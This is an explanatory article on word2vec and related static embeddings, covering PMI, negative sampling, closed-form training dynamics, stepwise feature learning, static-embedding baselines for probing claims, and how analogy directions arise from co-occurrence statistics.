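# Word2vec and other simple word embeddings as a test of what language models learn from co-occurrence

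## What word2vec is and why it is used as a test case

Word2vec represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. A program goes through a large body of text and adjusts the vectors according to which words appear near each other, until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) described the skip-gram model with negative sampling, the variant that most later research uses and the one "word2vec" refers to below. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so these vectors are called static embeddings.

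Large language models have long surpassed word2vec for practical use, but researchers who study those models still use it as a test case because it is so limited. It learns only from pairs of nearby words, and a close approximation of it has an exact mathematical solution. If word2vec vectors contain a city's rough position on the globe, for example, then that information was available in the pairs, with some qualifications discussed at the end of this section.

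### Words and the company they keep

The idea that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning comes from linguistics. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements the word occurs with and their positions. He argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". His example was the pair *oculist* and *eye-doctor*. The more text one collects, the more similar their environments become, apart from odd sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". *Lawyer* shares some of those environments but rarely appears in sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris suggested measuring the difference by removing *oculist* from its sentences, asking speakers to fill the gap, and counting how often they offered *lawyer*.

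This claim is now called the "distributional hypothesis". Harris meant it as a correlation. He denied that the structure of a language corresponds one to one with any independent structure of meaning, and pointed out that historical accidents can give one word several unrelated senses.

The slogan for the hypothesis, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). Textbooks tend to cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and found that their theories of meaning differ in many ways. Harris's theory is confined to relations among linguistic forms, while Firth's also includes the wider setting in which people use words. Word2vec belongs with Harris's theory because it learns only from text, but it is cruder than what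 he had in mind because it ignores the positions of the surrounding words.

### From text to pairs

Given the sentence *the oculist examined my left eye* and a window of two words on either side, the program pairs the centre word *examined* with *the*, *oculist*, *my* and *left*. It then moves one word along and does the same for *my*. The pairs don't record which word came first or how far apart the two were. Mikolov and colleagues listed indifference to word order as an inherent limitation, along with the inability to represent idioms. For example, the separate meanings of *Canada* and *Air* don't combine to give the airline Air Canada. To handle idioms, they found frequent phrases beforehand and treated each as a single word.

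*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) describes two more things the software's code does at this stage. First, it treats the window size as a maximum and picks a random size between one and that maximum for each centre word. With a maximum of five, an adjacent word always counts and a word five places away counts one time in five. Second, it discards many occurrences of very common words, keeping each with probability √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses about 98.6% of its occurrences. The program discards these words before it forms pairs, so the remaining words move closer together and the window reaches further in the original text than its nominal size.

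### Two tables and one update

Word2vec stores two vectors for every word, one in an "input" table for when it is the centre word and one in an "output" table for when it is a neighbour. The score of a pair is the dot product of the centre word's input vector and the neighbour's output vector, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Goldberg and Levy offer one reason for having two tables. Words rarely appear next to themselves, so the pair *dog*–*dog* should have a low score, but with a single table that score would be the dot product of a vector with itself, which cannot be negative. After training, most users keep the input table and discard the output table.

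In principle, the vectors should let one predict a word's neighbours out of the whole vocabulary, but this takes a lot of computation because every step involves a sum over roughly 100,000 to 10 million words. Negative sampling replaces this with the yes-or-no task of judging whether a pair of words came from the text or was made up by the program. For each real pair, the program keeps the centre word and pairs it with k random words. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words work well for small datasets and 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. By trial and error, they settled on drawing the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. Without the made-up pairs, the program could reach a perfect score by giving all words the same long vector.

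The effect of a single training step is easiest to follow in the equations of Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*. Call the pair's score s. The program converts it into a probability that the pair is real,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and subtracts the right answer, which is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. The result is the error. The neighbour's output vector then changes by

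−(learning rate) × (error) × (the centre word's input vector).

The centre word's input vector changes in the same way, except that its change is the sum of contributions from the real neighbour and every random word.

If the learning rate is 0.1 and all scores start at zero, σ(s) is 0.5. The error for a real pair is then −0.5, so the neighbour's output vector gains 0.05 times the centre word's input vector, which raises the pair's score. A random word's output vector loses the same amount, which lowers its score. If a pair later reaches a score of 3, σ(s) is about 0.95. Another real occurrence then adds only 0.005 times the input vector, while a chance appearance as a random pair subtracts 0.095 times it. Real pairs pull vectors together and random pairs push them apart, more weakly as the score approaches the right answer. Rong notes that "together" and "apart" refer here to the dot product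 rather than ordinary distance. He compares the process to words tied by strings, with the resting length of each string depending on how often the two words occur together.

### Co-occurrence probability and pointwise mutual information

That resting length has a formula. Write P(i) for the probability that a word picked from the corpus is word i, and P(i,j) for the probability that a pair picked from the list of pairs consists of i and j. The second quantity is the co-occurrence probability. If words fell into text independently of one another, P(i,j) would equal P(i) times P(j). Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how far the real figure departs from that:

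PMI(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

If P(i) is 0.01 and P(j) is 0.02, chance alone would give a co-occurrence probability of 0.0002, or 2 pairs in every 10,000. If the corpus has 8 in every 10,000, P(i,j) is 0.0008, which is 4 times the chance value, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The PMI would be zero at 2 pairs in every 10,000 and about −1.39 at 1 in every 20,000. For two words that never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity, which causes problems later.

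Training connects to PMI through a balance of forces. Suppose for simplicity that the program draws random words by their plain frequency. The pair i, j then comes up as a real pair at a rate P(i,j) and as a random pair at a rate k P(i) P(j). Pull and push cancel when

P(i,j) × (1 − σ(s)) = k × P(i) × P(j) × σ(s),

and solving for the score gives s = PMI(i,j) − log k. With one random word per real pair, the pair in the example would settle at 1.39. With five it would settle at −0.22, but log k lowers every pair's score by the same amount, so the differences between pairs survive. Levy and Goldberg proved this result in 2014, and Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *What the Vec?*, took it as the starting point for an account of why the vectors carry meaning.

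PMI measures whether two words occur together, not whether they have similar meanings. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* may rarely share a sentence, but each raises the probability of *glasses*, *prescription* and *examined* by about the same factor. If a word's PMI with every other word in the vocabulary is written as a row of numbers, near-synonyms have nearly equal rows, which is how Allen and colleagues define similarity in PMI terms. A word's vector is a compressed version of its row, so similar rows lead to similar vectors. This allows the distributional hypothesis to be stated in terms of arithmetic.

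In 2014, Goldberg and Levy ended their note by asking why the method produces good word representations, and answered "We don't really know". They called the intuitive link to the distributional hypothesis "very hand-wavy".

GloVe and latent semantic analysis are close relatives of word2vec. GloVe, from 2014, has the same architecture of two tables and dot products but a different training objective. Allen and colleagues write out its optimum, where the dot product equals the logarithm of the co-occurrence probability minus one adjustable constant for each of the two words. GloVe would also fit PMI if those constants equaled the logarithms of the words' frequencies, but they don't have to. Latent semantic analysis, from the 1990s, doesn't use step-by-step training. In its standard form, it counts how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the resulting table with singular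 value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra. All three methods learn only from pairwise co-occurrence.

### Transformers and probes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table of token embeddings. At this point the vectors are static, like those of word2vec. The network then passes them through layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from the vectors at other positions, normally only earlier ones because the training task is to predict the next token. The vectors between layers are the network's internal activations. After a few layers, the vector at the word *sharp* differs between *the pain was sharp* and *the suit was sharp*, whereas word2vec uses the same vector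 in both. A vector that depends on the surrounding text in this way is called a contextual representation.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a linear probe. For example, they might run the network on a few thousand city names, record the activation for each, and fit a formula that predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant. Then they test the formula on cities not used in the fitting.

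The usual score for a numerical property is R², which is one minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average. Take three people who died in 1700, 1800 and 1900. Guessing 1800 for all of them gives squared errors of 10,000, 0 and 10,000. A probe that predicts 1750, 1800 and 1850 has squared errors of 2,500, 0 and 2,500, so its R² is 1 − 5,000/20,000 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than always guessing the average scores below zero.

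A high R² on held-out items shows that the property is available in the vectors in a simple form, but not how it got there or whether the network uses it.

### A model one can solve

This research first uses word2vec as a small theory of representation learning. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the training objective with a polynomial that matches it closely when scores are small, and chose a convenient weighting of word pairs. With these changes, the final vectors can be calculated from the corpus statistics and the training settings. Researchers can therefore count word pairs in Wikipedia, calculate what geometry the vectors should have, and look for the same geometry in a transformer.

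*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses co-occurrence statistics to calculate how models arrange the months of the year, among other things. How often two months occur together depends mostly on the interval between them. Given that regularity, the calculation places the twelve months on a loop, and the researchers found the loop in both word embeddings and large language models.

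Given the assumptions, it is a theorem that pair statistics suffice to produce the loop in the simple model. The match supports a weaker conclusion about the transformer. Pair statistics could explain its loop, but a network that had worked out the calendar from sentences stating which month follows which might also arrange the months in a loop, so the loop alone doesn't show how the transformer came to have it. A match in finer detail is less likely to be accidental, and the theory does predict the size of each component of the curve as well as its overall shape. Karkada and colleagues go further and conclude that these shapes "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". Earlier findings that language models learn pairwise correlations between tokens before more complicated ones make a common origin plausible. Stronger evidence would require changing the statistics and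 seeing whether the geometry changes with them.

A prediction may fail in a transformer because the corpus lacked the regularity that the calculation assumed, or because one of the approximations broke down. Researchers can check both explanations on the word vectors. If the prediction holds for word vectors but fails for the transformer, something beyond the simple model's account of pair statistics is shaping the transformer's representation, although the failure doesn't identify what it is.

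### A control for other people's findings

The second use, as a static baseline, needs no theory. Suppose a probe reads the coordinates of cities from a transformer's activations with an R² of 0.9, and someone takes this as evidence of an internal map of the world. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) proposed running the same analysis on static embeddings of the city names, with the same type of probe, split into training and test items, and scoring metric. A name of several words gets the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the names, so whatever the probe can read from these vectors was already present in fixed associations between words.

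If the static baseline matches the transformer's score, the score alone does not support the claim that the transformer has an internal map, because the static vectors get the same score with no map and no computation over the name. The transformer may still have a map, and it may get its score in a different way from the static vectors. Barenholtz says explicitly that he does not claim language models lack internal models of the world.

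A lower score for the static baseline shows that the transformer's activations make more of the property available to a linear probe. It does not show that a deeper kind of representation explains the whole difference, because the two systems also differ in the amount of text, the training objective, the architecture, the use of context and the number of dimensions (300 against a few thousand), and the comparison cannot separate these effects. Static vectors are also a weak version of word association, since they pool all the senses of a word and averaging them discards word order. Their score is therefore the minimum that associations can support, and a system that tracked associations in context might do considerably better without having a map either.

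Partial matches are common, so much of the argument is about what the remaining difference consists of. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the property conflicts with the wording, such as items whose described location differs from the one their names suggest. This control cannot be applied to experiments that alter a model's activations and observe its behaviour, because a table of static vectors has no behaviour to alter.

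### How much "co-occurrence alone" covers

Both uses rely on the claim that the simple model has no information except which words occur together. That is true of word2vec's raw input, but the finished vectors also depend on choices people made.

Window size affects which words the model treats as similar. A wide window favours words that share a topic, such as *oculist* and *glasses*, while a narrow one favours words that could replace each other in a sentence, such as *oculist* and the names of other professions. Discarding common words widens the effective window, and Goldberg and Levy suspected that this helps partly by making the similarities more topical.

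The weighting of frequencies also affects the solution. Under the 3/4-power rule for random words, the balance point is no longer plain PMI. Common neighbours are drawn as random words less often than they would be in proportion to their frequency, so their scores end up higher. The difference is about 1.15 for one word relative to another a hundred times rarer, which is nearly as large as the PMI in the worked example. Karkada and colleagues handle such choices by attaching a weight to each pair in the formula, which makes the solution's dependence on them explicit.

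Compression probably matters most. In one experiment, Mikolov and colleagues used a vocabulary of 692,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers. A full table of PMI values for that vocabulary would have about 479 billion entries, while the two tables of vectors together hold about 415 million numbers. The vectors therefore cannot reproduce the table, and most pairs cannot reach the balance point above. Training finds an approximation, but not the one with the smallest squared error. PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever occur together, so a least-squares fit mostly fits those pairs and produces noticeably worse vectors. Which parts of the table the vectors preserve depends on the algorithm as much as on the text.

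Some baseline vectors contain information beyond co-occurrence. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the strings of letters inside it, so *Mozambique* and *Mozambican* start out alike because of their spelling. Entity vectors add more substantial information. Wikipedia2Vec, which Barenholtz uses alongside ordinary word vectors, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict which other articles share a link with that article and which words tend to appear near links to it. Paris in France and Paris in Texas therefore get different vectors. But someone must first match each name in the test to the right article, and doing so supplies knowledge of who or what the name refers to. A transformer has to infer this from the name.

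## Theory: which features are learned, and in what order

Word2vec's vectors are too short to hold the whole PMI table, so training keeps some patterns in the table and loses others. In 2025, Karkada and colleagues derived which patterns training keeps in their solvable version of the algorithm, a question that had been open until then.

### The optimum without a size limit

With s for the score of a pair, word2vec's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the sum over all pairs of words i and j of

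P(i,j) log(1 + e^(−s)) + k P(i) P(j) log(1 + e^s).

The first term produces the pull from real pairs, and the second produces the push from random ones. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), found the minimum by letting every score vary independently and take any value. Setting the derivative with respect to a score to zero then gives the balance point, s = PMI(i,j) − log k.

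In a trained model, every score for *oculist* uses the same *oculist* vector, so a change that corrects its score with *glasses* also shifts its score with *lawyer*. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the proof assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, but the longest vectors had 1,000 numbers. With those vectors, the loss was 6% to 7.4% above the theoretical minimum.

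Getting closer to the minimum loss doesn't reliably give better vectors. Levy and Goldberg represented each word, without training, by its row in a table of PMI − log k, with negative entries replaced by zeros. This table came within 0.0001% of the minimum loss. But on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the table's best version got 46.6% right, while word2vec's best version got 62.7%. On a mixed set of analogies, the table did better, by 65.5% to 61.9%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec does better on grammar because its loss gives more weight to frequent pairs.

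That weighting also makes the compressed problem hard. If each vector has d numbers, the matrix of all scores has a rank of at most d, so it is a sum of at most d simple patterns. Which of these matrices fits best depends on how the errors are weighted. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes word2vec's objective as a weighted sum of squared errors. For arbitrary weights, finding the best low-rank fit is NP-hard, so researchers know of no efficient method that always works and no general formula for which patterns the best fit keeps.

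With equal weights, the problem is easy to solve exactly by singular value decomposition. But plain least squares gives too much weight to pairs that rarely occur together. A pair that occurs 4 times as often as chance has a PMI of 1.39, and a pair that occurs a thousandth as often as chance has a PMI of −6.91. If a model gives both a score of zero, the squared errors are 1.9 and 47.7. The nearly absent pair counts 25 times as much, although its exact PMI may depend on one or two accidental occurrences in the corpus.

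Karkada and colleagues give another reason, which is that word2vec's loss is very flat over a wide region, so training for a realistic time ends far from the unconstrained minimum. Calculating that minimum and then compressing it therefore starts from the wrong point.

### An approximation with an exact solution

Karkada and colleagues instead approximated the loss and then solved the compressed problem exactly. They used a single table of vectors, so that a word has the same vector as centre word and as neighbour. Then they replaced the logarithms with their Taylor approximations around a score of zero:

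log(1 + e^(−s)) ≈ log 2 − s/2 + s²/8.

The approximation gives 0.318 at a score of 1, where the true value is 0.313. It also gives 0.318 at a score of 3, where the true value is only 0.049. The approximation rises after a score of 2, so it penalizes real pairs for scoring higher than that, which word2vec's own loss never does. The new loss is quadratic in the scores and quartic in the vectors, because each score is a product of two vectors.

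Let a be P(i,j) times whatever weight the training settings give to real pairs, and let b be P(i) P(j) times the weight for random pairs. After doubling and dropping constants, the loss for one pair is

a(s²/4 − s) + b(s²/4 + s) = (a + b)s²/4 − (a − b)s.

Completing the square turns this into

(a + b)/4 × (s − M*)² + constant, where M* = (a − b) / [½(a + b)].

The best score for the pair is therefore M*. If real and random pairs have equal weights, the weights cancel and

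M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i) P(j)].

This is the difference between the actual and chance co-occurrence probabilities, divided by their average. For the pair with an actual probability of 0.0008 and a chance probability of 0.0002, it is 0.0006/0.0005 = 1.2, while the PMI is 1.39.

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.2 |
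| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.996 |

M* is close to PMI only for word pairs that co-occur at near the chance rate, although Karkada and colleagues describe it as a very close approximation. For strongly associated pairs the two differ greatly, and M* is almost the same at 100 times the chance rate as at 1,000 times. The advantage of M* is that it always lies between −2 and 2, so no pair can dominate a least-squares fit.

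The factor (a + b) still gives some pairs more weight than others. Karkada and colleagues removed this difference by assuming training weights of 1/[P(i,j) + P(i) P(j)] for both real and random pairs, which makes a + b the same for every pair. The loss is then an unweighted sum of squared differences between the scores and M*, and a standard theorem of linear algebra (Eckart–Young–Mirsky) gives the best solution. The embeddings consist of the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

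For example, suppose a vocabulary has only four words, *oculist*, *glasses*, *lawyer* and *court*. Let M* be 0.625 for two medical words or two legal words (including a word paired with itself) and −0.375 for a medical word with a legal one. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The list (1, 1, −1, −1) contrasts the medical words with the legal ones. Multiplying it by the row for *oculist* gives 0.625 + 0.625 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 2, and the full matrix gives (2, 2, −2, −2), so the eigenvalue is 2. The list (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all four words alike, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so its eigenvalue is 0.5. The remaining eigenvalues are zero.

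Scaling both lists to length one turns their entries into ½ or −½. Multiplying the first list by the square root of 2 and the second by the square root of 0.5 then gives *oculist* and *glasses* the vector (0.71, 0.35), and *lawyer* and *court* the vector (−0.71, 0.35). The score of *oculist* with *glasses* is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and its score with *lawyer* is −0.5 + 0.125 = −0.375, as in M*. If each word had only one number, the model would keep only the contrast between medicine and law, and these scores would be 0.5 and −0.5.

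The solution determines the word vectors only up to a rotation, because rotating them all together leaves every dot product unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own, but the principal components do, because each corresponds to an eigenvector of M*. Karkada and colleagues call these eigenvectors the model's features.

### One feature at a time

The same simplifications make it possible to calculate the course of training. Suppose the learning rate is so small that training is a smooth process in time, and that the starting vectors already lie along the leading eigenvectors. Each feature then develops independently of the others. If v is the amount of variation the vectors have along a feature with eigenvalue λ, its rate of growth is

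dv/dt = v(λ − v).

While v is small it grows like compound interest at rate λ, and it levels off when it reaches λ. From a starting value v₀, it gets halfway after a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/v₀).

If both features in the four-word example start at a strength of 0.0001, the medical–legal contrast, with an eigenvalue of 2, reaches half its final strength after ½ × ln(20,000), or about 5 units of time. The feature common to all four words, with an eigenvalue of 0.5, takes 2 × ln(5,000), or about 17 units. At time 6, the contrast has reached 89% of its final strength and the common feature only 0.4%. The common feature doesn't reach 10% until about time 12.6, so for a long stretch in between, the model effectively has one dimension and its loss hardly changes.

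During that stretch, the score of *oculist* with *lawyer* is close to −0.5. It rises to its correct value of −0.375 when the model learns the common feature. An individual score can overshoot its correct value and then return to it, even though the corpus stays the same and the overall loss falls throughout.

Smaller starting vectors make the steps more distinct. With v₀ at 0.00000001, the halfway times become about 9.6 and 35.5. The gap between them more than doubles, while each rise takes as long as before.

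In real training, the vectors start in random directions. Karkada and colleagues argue that if these vectors are small enough, they align with the leading eigenvectors while still tiny, and the growth curves above apply from then on. Their derivation drops terms that stay small and is not a complete proof, though they expect it could be made rigorous. The closer two eigenvalues are, the smaller the starting vectors need to be to keep the features separate.

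If a model learns features in order of eigenvalue, stopping training early has the same effect as using shorter vectors, since both keep the leading features and leave out the later ones. Karkada and colleagues therefore study the course of training without running it, by calculating the solution for many vector lengths and treating the results as successive stages of training.

### Where the steps come from

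Stepwise learning was already familiar from a simpler kind of network. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied networks that learn the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. Their networks are linear, meaning that they only multiply the input by one table of weights and then by another. Multiplying the two tables together gives a single table that computes the same thing, but a network with two tables learns differently from a network with one.

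With two tables, an association of strength λ takes a time proportional to (1/λ) ln(λ/ε) to learn, where ε is its small starting value. The same formula applies to word2vec's features. With one table, the time is proportional to ln(λ/ε). For strengths of 2 and 0.5 and a starting value of 0.0001, learning takes about 5 and 17 units of time with two tables, but 9.9 and 8.5 with one, so one table learns both associations at nearly the same time. In a product of two tables, each table changes in proportion to the current size of the other, so associations compound, and stronger ones compound faster. Word2vec multiplies vectors by vectors in the same way.

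Saxe and colleagues also show why broad distinctions tend to be learned before fine ones. They generated items from a branching tree, like species in evolution, and proved that splits near the root produce stronger associations than splits near the tips. A network trained on such data therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. It also makes the same kind of temporary error as the four-word model. Its estimate that a salmon can fly rises while it learns what animals have in common, then falls as it learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues point out that children also temporarily believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones.

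Their solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other. Karkada and colleagues do not assume this about the text, but they need the assumption about weights instead. Neither theory predicts which distinctions in a corpus are strong, so one has to count word pairs to find out.

### The test on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 1.58 million English Wikipedia articles, 2 billion tokens in total. They used the 10,000 most common words, which make up 87% of the text, and vectors of 200 numbers. They trained word2vec and the approximate model on this corpus, and also calculated the solution directly from M*. The calculation took about ten minutes on an old consumer graphics card, compared with 12 hours for each careful training run.

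The vectors were tested on analogies and on two sets of word pairs, MEN and WordSim353, that people had rated for similarity. For the word pairs, the score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings.

| Method | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximate model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
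| M*, least-squares fit | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PMI with negatives set to zero, least-squares fit | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, least-squares fit | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The analogy scores are more informative than the similarity scores. PMI without its negative entries matches human similarity ratings about as well as word2vec does, so a good similarity score is weak evidence that two methods have learned the same thing. The small vocabulary excluded 47% of the analogy test's pairs, so the test covers only common words.

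Comparing the features directly gives stronger evidence. Karkada and colleagues measured how much the leading features of word2vec overlap with those of the other methods. They found that the approximate model's features match word2vec's closely, while those from positive PMI match less well. In both word2vec and the approximate model, the words nearest to the first component are personal names such as *jones*, *scott* and *frank*. Those nearest to the second include *government* and *council*, and those nearest to the third include *adjacent*, *located* and *bay*. They label these components biography, government and geography, which are common subjects of Wikipedia articles. Word2vec's eleventh component and the approximate model's tenth both concern warfare. The hundredth component has no recognizable topic in either model, and its nearest words in word2vec include *il*, *northern*, *worker*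 and *oak*.

The labels are the researchers' interpretations of short word lists, but the lists match between models however they are labeled. The features also depend on the corpus. Names come first because Wikipedia has so many biographies, and a collection of cookbooks would presumably have a different first component.

The predicted order of learning also matched what happened in training. For the approximate model, the calculated growth curves agreed with the observed ones even in absolute timing, although training used random batches and a learning rate well above zero. The match was qualitative for word2vec itself, whose features grew in a similar order but mixed somewhat with each other as they grew.

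### How much the assumptions matter

The weighting assumption matters most. When Karkada and colleagues relaxed the approximations separately, they found that this one produces the clean steps and makes the features independent. They defend it on the grounds that word2vec discards some occurrences of common words, which has a similar effect. Suppose each word in one pair is 100 times as common as each word in another pair. Without discarding, the common pair would occur 10,000 times as often by chance alone and have 10,000 times the weight in the loss. With discarding, each common word is only about 10 times as frequent as its rarer counterpart, if all four are well above the discarding threshold, so the ratio of the weights falls to about 100. Uniform weighting would reduce the ratio to 1, so discarding achieves about half of the assumed reduction on a logarithmic scale.

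Karkada and colleagues have an exact solution for one kind of unequal weighting, where the weight of each pair is the product of one factor per word. The features are then eigenvectors of a version of M* with rescaled rows and columns. For other weightings, the target is still M*, but Karkada and colleagues do not know which compressed version of it the model learns. The 3/4-power rule for drawing random words also falls outside the assumption, because it treats the centre word and its neighbour differently. They found empirically that the results still come close to word2vec's, and they call this somewhat surprising.

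They acknowledge that using a single table is a limitation, because the model then cannot represent eigenvectors of M* with negative eigenvalues. This doesn't matter in practice, because the model has room for only 200 eigenvectors, and on Wikipedia 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are zero or positive.

There is also some reason to expect a model with two embedding tables to behave like a model with one. A single table has to hold the square root of each association's strength, because the same vectors supply both sides of the product. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, training from small weights splits each association's strength evenly between two tables, so each also holds the square root. Levy and Goldberg had found experimentally that splitting the singular values of a PMI matrix this way gives much better word vectors than putting them all on one side, but they remarked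 that the theoretical reason was unclear.

The size of the starting vectors affects how sharply the steps stand out, but not the best fit to M*. The Wikipedia runs qualitatively matched word2vec with both small and standard-size starting vectors.

The Taylor approximation is poor for strongly associated pairs, yet the approximate model scores only three percentage points lower on analogies. This suggests that most of what the analogy test measures does not depend on modeling the strongest associations accurately. The approximate model might do worse on a task that relied on fixed phrases or rare names. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe or train at the largest scales.

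### How directions for concepts form

Some concepts don't have their own feature. For example, the difference between *went* and *going* is not an eigenvector of M*. It may still be a consistent direction if the same subtraction gives a similar result for other verbs. Analogies by vector addition rely on this consistency. Karkada and colleagues studied how such directions emerge from the features.

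They took about 30 word pairs for a relation, calculated the difference vector for each pair, and made a matrix of the dot products between all the difference vectors. If the differences were identical, this matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue. If they were unrelated, its eigenvalues would follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which random matrix theory predicts for pure noise. In the actual matrices, most eigenvalues followed this distribution, but one was far larger than the rest and corresponded mainly to the average difference vector. Each difference vector is thus a shared direction plus what looks like random variation.

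The shared direction is concentrated in a few leading features, while the noise is spread over many. For verb tenses, many of the leading features relate to history or change over time. As the vectors gain dimensions or training continues, the model first learns the features that make up the shared direction, then more and more features that add only noise, so the direction becomes clearer at first and noisier later.

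Karkada and colleagues tracked this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the largest eigenvalue divided by the average of all the nonzero eigenvalues. The ratio rose and then fell as the vectors gained dimensions, and relations whose ratio peaked higher tended to have better analogy scores. Those scores often stayed high after the ratio dropped. Words lie further apart in a space with more dimensions, so the right answer can remain the nearest word even when the prediction is less accurate.

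The fit to random matrix theory deserves some caution. The theory applies to very large matrices, and these have about 30 rows. Karkada and colleagues also adjusted one parameter by hand for each relation. The vectors have 256 dimensions, but in the best fit the noise had only 50 to 98 effective dimensions, depending on the relation. The noise is therefore not fully random, and they suggest it is larger in some directions than in others.

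Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a similar rise and fall exactly, in a linear network that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. They take the difference between the average square and the average circle among red objects, do the same among blue objects, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction whatever the colour. If A is the strength of the consistent shape difference and B the strength of the part that reverses with colour, the cosine is

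(A − B) / (A + B).

Suppose A and B follow the word2vec-like growth curves, both starting at 0.0001, with A growing towards 2 and B towards 0.5. The cosine starts at 0, reaches 0.998 at time 6 and is still 0.986 at time 10, but ends at 0.6. The direction is nearly perfect while the model has learned only the consistent part, and it gets worse as the model learns the rest.

For their own network, Yang and colleagues prove that the final ratio B/A is the square root of the product of the corresponding input and target ratios. With input and target ratios of 0.5 and 0.125, the final ratio is 0.25 and the cosine is again 0.6. The starting weights don't affect this final value, but they determine how high the cosine climbs beforehand. As the starting weights approach zero, the peak approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit. A network that starts from tiny weights could therefore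 seem to have a perfectly consistent direction at any realistic stopping point, even if longer training would make that direction less consistent.

Earlier theories predicted perfect alignment at the end of training. This theory predicts it only if the inputs or the targets have no part that reverses. Small image-recognition networks behaved as predicted, with larger starting weights leading to lower peaks. The exact solution requires strong symmetry between the two properties and an output layer that is always at its best setting. The training task is also supervised prediction, whereas word2vec learns to distinguish real word pairs from random ones.

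Yang and colleagues also studied nonlinear networks, which the theory of word2vec does not cover. They proved that in very wide two-layer networks, two common types of nonlinearity cannot strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it. When they removed one nonlinear step from the open language model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. The accuracy of linear probes on new examples rose by about one percentage point on average.

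## Theory: how co-occurrence produces word analogies

If one takes the word2vec vector for *king*, subtracts *man* and adds *woman*, the nearest word to the result is often *queen*, excluding the three input words. The four words lie roughly at the corners of a parallelogram. The same arithmetic works with varying success for other relations, such as *walk* to *walked* or *France* to *Paris*. Researchers call the difference between two word vectors an offset, so the claim is that the offsets *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are nearly equal.

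Word2vec is not trained to produce analogies. Its loss scores one pair of words at a time and never compares one offset with another. Karkada and colleagues describe the ability as emerging spontaneously. Explaining it therefore requires showing that the parallelogram is present in the co-occurrence probabilities and survives compression into short vectors.

### Equal ratios

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tried to identify the properties a model needs for such regularities to appear. They started by observing that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In their corpus, *solid* is about nine times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while *gas* is about twelve times as likely to appear near *steam* as near *ice*. The ratio is close to 1 for *water*, which is related to both, and for *fashion*, which is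 related to neither.

For gender, the corresponding assumption is that every context word χ satisfies

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) ≈ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman).

If *beard* is four times as likely near *king* as near *queen*, it should also be four times as likely near *man* as near *woman*. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, and the overall frequency of χ cancels out, so

PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ) ≈ PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ).

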